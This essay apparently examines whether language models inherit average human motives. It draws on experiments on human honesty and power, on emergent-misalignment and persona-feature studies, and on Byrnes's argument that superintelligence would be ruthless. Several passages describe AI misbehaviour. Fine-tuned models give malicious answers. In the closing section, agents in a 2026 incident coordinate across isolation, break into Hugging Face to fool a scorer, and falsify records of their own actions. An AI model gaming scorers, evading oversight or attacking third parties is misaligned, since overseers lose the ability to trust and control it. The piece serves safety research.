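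Harsanyi's theorem describes what a consistent group agent would have to be like, but it gives no reason to think that training on text produces one. Log loss rewards good predictions of what Ann, Ben and Cat will each write, and a mixture can make those predictions without combining their wishes. A consistent average also wouldn't obviously be safer than an inconsistent one. An agent with the utility function U would choose whatever outcome had the highest total, and Byrnes expects searching for outcomes to make AIs ruthless. Ordinary decency depends partly on scruples, such as a refusal to lie, and these don't fit easily into a sum over outcomes. An averaged mind that cycled between options would be less able to carry out a long plan to take over the world, but other people could more easily steer it into helping with their own takeover plans.

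### Familiar failings

Even if an averaged human had serious faults, people would at least recognise them. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour from a human-like assistant to come from traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment, rather than from drives nobody has thought of. Human text contains many examples of these traits, which researchers can use to study how a model represents them. If a model has to represent a trait to act it out, a monitor may be able to detect that representation while the model is running.

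There is some evidence for this. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and others on versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. Wang's group found a feature that was more active in these versions, and turning it up or down made the bad behaviour stronger or weaker. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Other failings show in a model's behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did, as a person's might.

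If an assistant has human-like failings, remedies that work on people may also work on it. An assistant that sees itself as something like a person and thinks people have mistreated it might come to resent them and sabotage its developer's work. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend treating the assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

Some familiar failings don't come from ordinary people. When the same researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote next that the goal was to make paperclips, an idea presumably learned from stories and essays about dangerous AIs. An auditor would recognise this goal at once, although it isn't part of average human psychology.

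Recognising a vice is also easier than stopping it. Companies have known about embezzlement for centuries and still lose money to it. Suppose that 2% of a million conversations involve a malign character, and that a monitor catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It misses 1,000 malign conversations and raises 9,800 false alarms. That error rate could be acceptable for a chatbot, since most malign conversations do limited damage, but not for a system that could do something irreversible given a single chance. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that it would be good news if people really were ruthless, because it would mean that laws and norms already restrain ruthless minds remarkably well. Another replied that laws and norms barely restrain human sociopaths and wouldn't restrain a much cleverer AI.

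Reviewers most easily catch the failings that averaging would already have reduced. A reviewer will probably notice sadism or paranoia because most people don't have it. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that nearly everyone shares, and the reviewer is likely to share it too, so an assistant that subtly favours the reviewer's own group may seem to have good judgement.

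## How ordinary people behave with power or without observers

Most of what we know about ordinary decency comes from people who could be caught, punished or shunned. Roger Dearnaley, who has written several essays on aligning language models, thinks this evidence is therefore a poor guide to how a human-like AI would behave if it were far more powerful than everyone else.

### Dearnaley's argument

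The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People care about each other, but usually less than they care about themselves, so their interests can conflict.
2. Part of what keeps them decent is outside them. Other people are about as capable as they are, so cooperation pays better than fighting, and anyone who breaks the law has a fair chance of being caught.
3. A language model that learns from human text produces characters with the same mix of motives.
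4. A system far more capable than people would escape both checks.
5. So a human-like character in that position would be dangerous, even if it would have made a perfectly good neighbour.

For the fourth step, Dearnaley imagines an AI ten times as clever as anyone who makes or enforces laws. It could commit an ordinary crime without leaving evidence, or do something terrible that no legislator had thought to forbid. Dearnaley thinks guilt and shame would weaken too, because they are largely a person's forecast of what others would do if they found out.

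Dearnaley supports the conclusion by pointing to autocrats such as Stalin and Pol Pot, and to how people treat animals, over which they have enormous power. People love their pets, yet they neuter them and breed them for looks, sometimes in ways that harm their health. Farm animals fare much worse. People don't have to be psychopaths to act in these ways, and Dearnaley expects an ordinary law-abiding person to become a little less law-abiding when sure of escaping detection. The worry is specific to great power, since Dearnaley thinks people know fairly well how to manage human-like minds no more powerful than their own.

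Rulers' dependence on their subjects is another check on their power. In *The perennial alignment problem*, Freestone argues that early humans kept bad leaders in line because a few weaker men could murder a strong one in his sleep. He also cites a finding that oil-producing states are 50% more likely to have autocratic rulers, and suggests that a ruler who lives off oil needs his people less than one who lives off their harvest. According to *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, even today's dictators rely on other people to stay in charge, and an AI workforce could end that reliance.

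All this makes the second step plausible, but it doesn't show how much of people's decency would disappear without the checks. Psychologists and economists have some evidence on that.

### Honesty when nobody can check

In a typical experiment on lying, people roll a die in private and earn a dollar for each spot they report. Honest reports would average $3.50, and if everyone lied as much as possible the average would be $6. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies* (2019), combined 565 experiments on this and three similar tasks, covering about 44,000 choices. The average claim for a die roll was $4.24, which is 30% of the way from complete honesty to complete dishonesty.

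Nobody can tell which individuals lied, but the totals give an estimate. A sixth of people should roll a 1. If only a twelfth report one, about half of those who rolled it must have lied. This gives an upper limit for everyone else, because people who roll a 1 have the most to gain. The average results were:

| Task | What people could lie about | Share who lied |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | The number they rolled | At most 52% |
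| Coin flip | Whether they won the toss | About 30% |
| Puzzles | How many they had solved | 48% |
| Advice to another player | Which option would earn that player more | 51% |

Roughly half of people, and more than that on the coin flip, turned down easy money they could have had by lying. Many liars didn't take everything on offer either. Dividing the average overclaim by the share of liars suggests that those who lied about a die roll took, on average, about 60% of the extra money available, and those who lied about puzzles took about 35%. This restraint may be partly caution, since hardly anyone solves all the puzzles and a perfect score would look suspicious.

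The result in the last row of the table reflects worse on people, because half of them lied even though this took money from another participant and the researchers could see that they were lying.

Gerlach and colleagues also found fewer liars where researchers could trace individual results, as Dearnaley's second step would predict. But only 4% of the die-roll experiments recorded people's true rolls. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research, counts 129 die-roll results in the analysis, so the die-roll part of this comparison depends on about five results.

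The figures have other weaknesses. Students took part in 77% of the experiments, most of which were in the United States, Germany and similar countries. People lied more in laboratories than in field studies, and there were signs that journals had favoured striking results. Since then, journals have retracted several articles on dishonesty amid allegations of fraud. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, Hertwig concludes that dishonesty depends systematically on the situation and isn't simply a trait of the individual. If that is right, there is no single rate at which the average person cheats, and a rate measured in one situation may be of little use in predicting behaviour in a very different one.

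### The lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), a much larger field experiment, had more encouraging results. Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, theatres, post offices, hotels and public offices in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained the equivalent of $13.45 in local currency. The assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to deal with it and left.

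Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also put $94.15 in some wallets. Employees there contacted the owner about 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there.

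Cohn and colleagues explain this with two motives, concern for the owner and reluctance to see oneself as a thief. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that contained a key, which is valuable only to the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it contained. As the sum increased, this reluctance seems to have grown faster than the temptation to keep the money.

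Security cameras and witnesses made no meaningful difference to this pattern, which counts against fear of being caught as the main explanation. However, the employees were at their desks, and the person who had handed over the wallet could have come back to ask about it, so they were hardly unobserved. As Scientific American notes, the study doesn't show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street. Even among wallets containing $94, 28% produced no message to the owner. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries.

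The two sets of results are compatible if people mainly avoid acts that feel like theft. Keeping a stranger's wallet clearly feels like theft, but overreporting a die roll by a couple of spots, at the expense of a research budget, may feel more like winning a game. An averaged human would then be fairly trustworthy in situations that people have long recognised as stealing, and less so in unfamiliar situations where nobody has yet decided what counts as stealing. A very powerful AI would presumably face many unfamiliar situations of this kind.

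### Power over other people's pay

Economists have also tested how ordinary people use a little power. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues appointed some participants as leaders and let them decide how much real money they and their followers would get. Leaders could take more for themselves, but their followers lost 6 units for every 5 the leaders gained. Some leaders had more followers or more options than others.

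The researchers describe a leader's choice with a simple model, which we can write as

U = L + gx − c(p) · max(x − n, 0)

L is the leader's starting pay, x is how far the leader raises it at the followers' expense, and g is the gain from each step. The norm n is how far people think a leader may fairly go. Each step beyond n causes the leader discomfort c(p), which the researchers expected to fall as power p rises. A small drop in discomfort can change behaviour a lot. For example, if each step gains 5 and the discomfort is 6, the leader stops at the norm. If power reduces the discomfort to 4, every further step is worth taking, so the leader goes as far as the rules allow.

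In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers behaved more selfishly, and so did leaders with more options. The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who scored higher on a personality measure of honesty were less selfish at the start, but this didn't protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was greatest among leaders who had both high power and high testosterone.

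This is some of the best evidence for Dearnaley's view, because the leaders hadn't sought their positions, but it is modest. The sums were small, the power lasted only as long as the experiment, and an average effect doesn't mean that every leader became corrupt. Mead (2018) stresses that not everyone misuses power, and suggests that high testosterone may predispose people to do so. An averaged human would presumably fall between the most and least corruptible leaders in the experiment.

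### Obedience

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the most famous evidence that ordinary people will do terrible things. He told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter ordered them to give a man in another room an electric shock for each wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts, even after the man had stopped responding.

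Obedience was much lower in other versions. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, only 10% of people gave the maximum shock. People also behaved better in a version where the experimenter couldn't see them. He left the room and gave his orders by telephone, and about a fifth of people gave the maximum shock, while some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had asked for.

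Critics have since weakened the original story. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's recordings and interviewed participants, found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press participants harder, and that many participants doubted the shocks were real. A later analysis of Milgram's records found that those who believed in the shocks were more likely to disobey. Other psychologists think participants continued because they believed in the experiment's scientific purpose, and point out that participants tended to refuse when given the bluntest order, that they had no other choice.

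Ethical rules now prevent researchers from fully repeating Milgram's experiment. Jerry Burger stopped his 2009 version at 150 volts, where the man first demands to be let out, and found that 70% of people were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% in a similar version of Milgram's. In a Polish study from 2017, 72 of 80 people pressed all ten switches they were asked to press. The basic finding has held up at the lower voltages, although researchers still dispute the reasons for it.

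The people in these experiments had little power and, unlike those in the die-roll experiments, were acting under orders while somebody watched. An AI with the same tendency to obey might do serious harm because its user told it to. People who refuse orders are also one of the checks on a dictator, who needs thousands of others to cooperate and can expect some to refuse. But copies of one model with the same instructions would be more likely to all obey or all refuse.

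### What rulers can show about everyone else

Dearnaley challenges readers to name three autocrats who used unchecked power mainly for the good of their people, and admits having only one candidate. That is a terrible record, but autocrats are not a random sample of humanity.

Most rulers fought for the job. Suppose 5% of people are ruthless, and ruthless people are twenty times as likely as others to reach the top. About 51% of rulers will then be ruthless, ten times the share in the population. Rulers also have reason to be afraid, because losing power has often meant death for them and their families, so some of their cruelty was an attempt to stay alive. An average person who simply received secure power might be neither ruthless nor afraid.

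Heirs are closer to a random draw, because they get power by birth. The sample is still imperfect, since a royal upbringing may teach a child that other people exist to serve him, and heirs often have rivals. Leopold II inherited the Belgian throne, and a constitution and a parliament limited what he could do in Belgium. While he was king, he also ruled the Congo as his own property, and his agents there used hostage-taking and mutilation to make people collect rubber. His character was the same in both places, so the lack of checks in the Congo must explain much of the difference, along with racism and the money to be made. But Leopold had gone looking for a colony, which an average heir might not have done.

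The Russian landowners who inherited serfs are a larger and more ordinary group. Many were not especially cruel, but most lived off their serfs' forced labour until the state abolished serfdom in 1861, because giving it up would have cost them their income. This suggests that people with inherited power over others often care about them a little, but not enough to treat them kindly when doing so would cost a lot of money.

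How an AI came to power would matter for the same reason. If people handed control to an AI that behaved like an averaged human, it would resemble an heir or one of Bendahan's appointed leaders. If an AI had to seize power, only characters willing to seize it would have any. With a mixture of characters, the selection problem would then return, because even if 98% of them would leave power alone, the AI in charge would be one of the other 2%.

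### Could a secure ruler afford to be kind?

Some optimists reply that history is a poor guide to absolute power because nobody has ever had it. Past rulers were insecure, short of resources and badly informed. In the late 1950s a Soviet regional party chief promised to triple meat production, then met his target by slaughtering so many animals that output collapsed. Much of the suffering under dictatorships came from mistakes like this, and much of the rest from greed or fear. A secure superintelligence would have little need for anyone's labour and no reason to fear a rebellion, so kindness would require little sacrifice and slight goodwill might be enough. Some of these optimists also think that secure power would improve a person over time, since most people would rather be loved than hated and would have centuries to reconsider their mistakes.

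This is a serious reply to the evidence from serfdom, where kindness required a large sacrifice. But nobody has observed a person with that much security, so the claim that security makes people better is a guess. Comfort can also make people complacent. A ruler who never has to listen to criticism may never ask for it, and a well-meaning one might still force an ideology or a religion on everyone.

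The reply also depends on people wanting others to do well. Althaus warns in *David Althaus's Shortform* that some people want outsiders to suffer, and that future technology could let them inflict that suffering on an enormous scale. He mentions concentration camps, the Gulag and the idea of hell.

People's treatment of animals may be the closest thing we have to a test of how they behave with power. Chickens can't rebel, and many shoppers in rich countries could easily afford eggs from hens that had lived better lives, yet a great many buy the cheap ones. The better eggs do cost a little more, so an optimist can say that people would choose them if the price were the same. Most people also care much more about other humans than about chickens. Whether that helps us depends on whether a human-like AI would count us as its own kind. If it did, it might treat us like fellow citizens or at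 least like distant relatives. If it didn't, pets would be the more worrying comparison, because people love their pets and still control their lives.

### From people to a text predictor

The participants in these studies got hungry, many had families to provide for, and they could spend the money they won. A text predictor has none of these needs, but it has learned to write as if it did. Some effects of power and temptation may therefore carry over to it more than others.

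Some causes of human behavior can't carry over directly to a model. A model has no testosterone, so if the hormone itself made leaders more selfish, that mechanism is missing, though a model might still write selfish leaders because it has read about so many. Greed may not carry over directly either, since it isn't clear what a model would buy. A model with no needs of its own might be less tempted than a person by a dollar for each spot on a die, but developers can supply a substitute for greed by giving it a goal such as maximizing profit.

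Fear of death is harder to dismiss, because a character that writes as if it were afraid of being switched off might try to prevent the shutdown, whether or not it felt anything. Heylighen's claim that models have no drives of their own is reassuring only if the drives they have learned to portray don't affect what they do.

The motives that restrain people may be just as fragile. Dearnaley reports that models work harder when a prompt offers them a tip, but doubts that this would last in a system with enough memory to notice that the tips were never paid. A character that realised it was an AI might also stop caring about public acclaim or a good reputation among neighbours. Reluctance to see oneself as a thief seems more likely to carry over to an AI, because it doesn't depend on having a body and a character with a firm idea of itself as honest could have something similar.

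Hardly anyone writes down what they did with a private die roll, so a model must learn about unobserved behaviour mostly from confessions, fiction and people's opinions of each other. Those opinions can be badly wrong. When Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict the American results, they expected employees to report 73% of wallets with no money, 65% with the smaller sum and 55% with the larger one. In fact, the reporting rate rose with the amount of money, which 279 leading economists also failed to predict. In a University of Zurich announcement, Cohn says people mistakenly assume that others are selfish. A model that learned from such assumptions could play a character who is less honest than a real person.

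Text about absolute power has a similar bias. Histories of absolute rulers mostly describe people who fought to get or keep power, and novelists find tyrants more interesting than contented kings. A model continuing the story of an ordinary woman who suddenly controls the world has no real examples to draw on. It may well make her a tyrant, even if most people in her place would have behaved better.

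## How later training changes the motives a predictor starts with

Developers usually train a predictor further before releasing it. This training can make some of its characters more likely, change the characters themselves, or add goals that none of them had. How much of the original mixture of human motives remains depends on which of these happens.

### Training examples as evidence

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of their theory in which fine-tuning is just conditioning, so each example changes the odds on the Assistant's character as a dishonest act did for the writer in the change example:

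p(type | example) ∝ p(type) · p(example | type)

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that its Assistant is a careful programmer, 9% that it is a careless one and 1% that it is a malicious one. When a user asks for an ordinary program, the careful programmer leaves a security hole 1% of the time, the careless one 20% and the malicious one 80%. Training on insecure programs then changes the odds like this:

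| | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After one insecure program | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| After two | 1% | 36% | 63% |
| After one that the user asked for | 90% | 9% | 1% |

The last row assumes that all three types are equally likely to write insecure code when asked, so that example gives no evidence about which type wrote it. After five unrequested insecure programs, the probability of the malicious type is above 99%. Malicious programmers are presumably also more likely to lie and give dangerous advice, so training on insecure code alone could produce an assistant that also does those things.

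A model can learn how a character behaves from descriptions alone, without examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of such answers.

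### Bad advice about cars and plans to rob banks

In 2025 Betley and others found that training on insecure code does have such broad effects, which they named emergent misalignment. The training set had 6,000 requests for Python programs, each answered with insecure code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). After training on it, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice.

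Wang and colleagues tried eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. The researchers trained models on each set of answers and tested them with 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Every set of wrong answers produced malicious models, but the correct answers didn't. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

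The same thing happened with reinforcement learning, in which the models wrote their own answers and got higher scores for wrong ones. A score carries far less information than an example answer, so Wang and colleagues think malice must be easy to specify, perhaps because the models already represent it. Some of these models referred in their private reasoning to playing a "bad boy" character.

### The characters that the training brings out

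To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, each active in only some kinds of text. They had trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, turned each one up in the original model, and kept the ten that most affected misalignment.

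The strongest feature was the one mentioned earlier that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made GPT-4o write like a comically evil villain. Several other features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four smaller open-weight models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made the models give misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, turning up a single feature in a well-behaved version raised the rate to 62%, higher than any of the harmful training had produced. Turning up randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

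The researchers then searched a million web pages for the text that most strongly activated 23 of these harmful features. They found descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. The companies haven't published their pretraining data, but the models probably learned from pages like these. The search doesn't prove that such pages created the features.

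These results are hard to reconcile with a single averaged character. If pretraining had blended everyone into one mildly decent person, training on bad car advice might have produced a less competent mechanic, but there would have been no villain to bring out. A mixture of characters can include villains that are unlikely to appear until later training makes them more likely. Many of these villains are also fictional, and a comically evil character is not much like any real person, let alone the average one.

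Each feature is only part of a character, however. The three strongest features in another model, Gemma 2 9B, produced different faults: dreams of being worshipped, rigid opinions about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation. A badly trained assistant might therefore combine several vices that no single writer had. This would be a blend but not an average, because training would have selected traits because they were bad.

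Vetter and colleagues also found that human-written text about villains did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. When they fine-tuned models on cleaned-up versions of the web pages, the models mostly stayed harmless or became incoherent. They then had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on questions and answers based on random pages.

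They suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing bad character to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. This fits the conditioning view fairly well, because villainous text is evidence about its speaker, who is the villain when the text is a speech on a web page but the Assistant when it answers a user's question. But Vetter and colleagues can't yet tell whether the cause was the question-and-answer format or something about the way models write.

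### When the user asks for bad code

Betley and others had also trained models on the same insecure programs, but with users asking for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. These models didn't become broadly malicious in the original tests. This is what we'd expect from the last row of the table, and it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that training on insecure code is harmful whatever the context.

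Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the idea into a general technique. In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. The model later answered in English but often still in capitals. They also added an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant to training examples of insecure code. After training, and without the instruction, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer malicious answers to other questions.

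Tan and colleagues think a training example changes a model less when the instruction has already made the example unsurprising. Marks and colleagues compare the effect to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches acting, whereas praise for real bullying teaches bullying.

One of Tan and colleagues' results is harder to explain this way. Models also became somewhat misaligned after training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceived bad intentions in these answers. But odd taste in music is weak evidence of wanting to harm anyone, even if a person who gives such answers may well be trying to annoy people. If the conditioning view can explain this result too, it may be too flexible to test.

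Asking for the bad code also protects against malicious answers less than it first appeared to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the version with the legitimate requests and confirmed that it gave almost no malicious answers to ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions like the requests in the training set, 7.1% of its answers were malicious, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

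They found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave malicious answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as part of a Python program. Wang and colleagues had almost completely reversed GPT-4o's misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 helpful examples and still got malicious answers 0.41% of the time with the Python format. The repair therefore worked well, but a test with neutral questions would not have detected the remaining malicious behavior.

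On the conditioning view, these models have learned that the Assistant is malicious in some contexts and not in others. That might also explain why training on 6,000 insecure programs doesn't make a model malicious every time, even though the arithmetic in the table suggests it would.

Other evidence shows that later training does more than select characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about making a biological weapon, with no sign of a conversation with an assistant. A pure predictor would continue the document, but the model changed the subject every time. They also cite work that found features in post-trained models with no counterpart in the base models, though in one study these were under 1% of the total. They conclude that the strict conditioning view is too strong.

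### Love, freedom and the pull of the starting point

During reinforcement learning, developers often use a reward model to score an assistant's replies. They make one by training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of replies. One might expect the reward model to reflect those people's values.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the rest on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model had scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one had scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human choices.

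The difference held across the ten models. Compared with the models based on Llama, the ones based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher and words about ability and achievement lower. Psychologists would call the difference medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The two groups still had a lot in common, since an average of 5 of the top ten words in the Gemma group and 3.7 in the Llama group were about relationships.

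Christian and colleagues found the same difference in pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama. They also trained reward models from both on identical data, and describe the bias as "surprisingly durable". The starting point can therefore influence an assistant both through the model that becomes the assistant and through the reward model that scores it.

This supports the idea that pretraining leaves lasting values, but it is some evidence against the idea that those values are humanity's average. Two models that had each averaged humanity should agree about love and freedom. The companies probably used different samples of text, which could explain the disagreement, but then each model has the average of its own sample. In any case, a ranking of words is very different from a motive.

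Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a related but more tentative result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*. They used a pretrained model's activations on the test questions to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning helps explain when the starting point persists. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from where it started. Christian and colleagues give the ideal result of such training:

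π_new(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π_base is the original model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating on evidence, with the reward term in place of the likelihood.

Suppose the original model cheats 1% of the time, and cheating earns one point more than honest work. After weak training, with β = 1, the model cheats 2.7% of the time. Stronger training raises this to 60% with β = 5 and 99.6% with β = 10. Ten rounds of training with β = 1 give the same result as one round with β = 10 if developers measure drift from the latest version each time.

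### Byrnes's dilemma

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that the mildness of human imitators won't last on the way to superintelligence, and puts the argument as a dilemma:

- If language models go on getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will stay fairly mild but never get far beyond what people have written. Someone will then build superintelligence another way, using consequentialist search.
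- If someone does get language models far beyond human knowledge, it will be by giving them the full power of consequentialist search, and they will lose the mildness that came from imitation.

Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without anybody supplying training data. To do the same, the models would have to keep learning, with some filter on which new ideas they kept. Byrnes argues that the filter has to favor ideas that achieve results, because otherwise errors would pile up. Over the centuries, what the models learned this way would dilute what they had learned from people.

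One commenter replies that invention is something people do, so a good enough imitator would invent things too. Human inventors pursue goals but also have social instincts, and a model that imitated how they invent might also pick up their restraint. Byrnes answers that a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between, so it couldn't teach itself a field that nobody has written about.

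This answer is a February 2026 prediction about what language models can't do, and such predictions have often failed quickly. But Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on it being right. If language models turn out to be good inventors, the question is whether whatever made them good at inventing also made them ruthless.

Another commenter thinks a human-like character would probably survive, at least in systems that come before superintelligence. People interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have. They also set goals, get better at achieving them, and often notice when a goal is leading them away from what they care about. A model might check its own learning in the same way, and developers could keep training its character as it learned. Byrnes asks where the training signal would come from. He argues that any signal firm enough to keep the learning on track would amount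 to an objective, which the model would eventually pursue ruthlessly.

The reinforcement learning formula suggests that both could be right, depending on how well developers can detect bad behaviour. Suppose cheating still earns one extra point, but character training takes away 1.2 points whenever a grader notices it. If graders always notice, cheating loses 0.2 points overall, and even strong training with β = 10 reduces the rate of cheating from 1% to about 0.1%. If they notice only half the time, cheating gains 0.4 points on average, and the rate rises to about 36%. So continued training can preserve a good character, but not if bad behaviour goes unnoticed often enough to increase the average reward. Detection is likely to get harder as models become cleverer than their graders, which supports Byrnes's view.

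### What the agents of July 2026 were after

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far of agents pursuing something their developer didn't want. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of it by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

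According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers.

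The agents also researched ways to falsify records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale. But their target was the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI tools that often made mistakes. Their account of the agents' motives also relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may omit some of what influenced the agents.

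Much of the behaviour resembles ordinary human cheating. Students facing an impossible exam might also compare notes, divide the work and warn newcomers about mistakes. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn. But many people in the experiments on lying turned down easy money, and most would presumably stop well before attacking another company to pass a test. At least one agent refused to take part, on the grounds that the attack was malicious.

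A trained drive to score well better explains what the agents were trying to achieve, because they went to great lengths for a score that had no other use to them. METR (2025) had already found that models which cheated in its tests knew users didn't want them to. This rules out an innocent misunderstanding, though human cheats usually know the rules too. The agents' willingness to risk failure for the group doesn't fit a drive to maximise their own scores. It could come from a drive to get such tasks passed in general, or from loyalty to a team, which a model could easily have learned from human text.

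The investigators' account does not require an alien goal. The agents' stated reasons make sense to anyone who has wanted to pass a test, although an agent with a stranger motive might not have written it down. The most likely explanation seems to be that the agents got their drive from reinforcement learning and much of their way of pursuing it from human text.

Comparing how often different models cheat on the same tests would help show whether later training affects their honesty. The leading models all learned from enormous amounts of human text, so if they had simply inherited an average person's honesty, they should cheat at similar rates. If one model cheated in 1% of runs and another in 50%, differences in later training would be a more plausible cause, though differences in ability might contribute.

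A trained drive and a human-like character can also develop together. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks for reward. It gave no malicious answers in their main test, but it had become more deceptive and the villain feature had become more active. On the conditioning view, rewarding a model for cheating also gives it evidence that the Assistant is a cheater.

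Some experiments could help tell the explanations apart:

| Experiment | Human-like cheating | Trained drive to score | Alien goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test versions saved at different stages of reinforcement learning | Present from the start | Grows with training | Could appear at any stage |
| Tell the agent that nobody will score its work | Falls, since there is little to gain | Almost disappears | Continues if it serves the goal |
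| Point out that cheating would hurt a particular person | Falls sharply | Falls only a little | Falls only a little |

The last two experiments work only if the agent believes what it is told, and an agent that has spent days trying to outwit a scorer may not believe it. Testing saved versions of the agent partly avoids this problem, but only the companies have them. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate which motives led to their most serious incidents and how training produced those motives, ideally with independent researchers.
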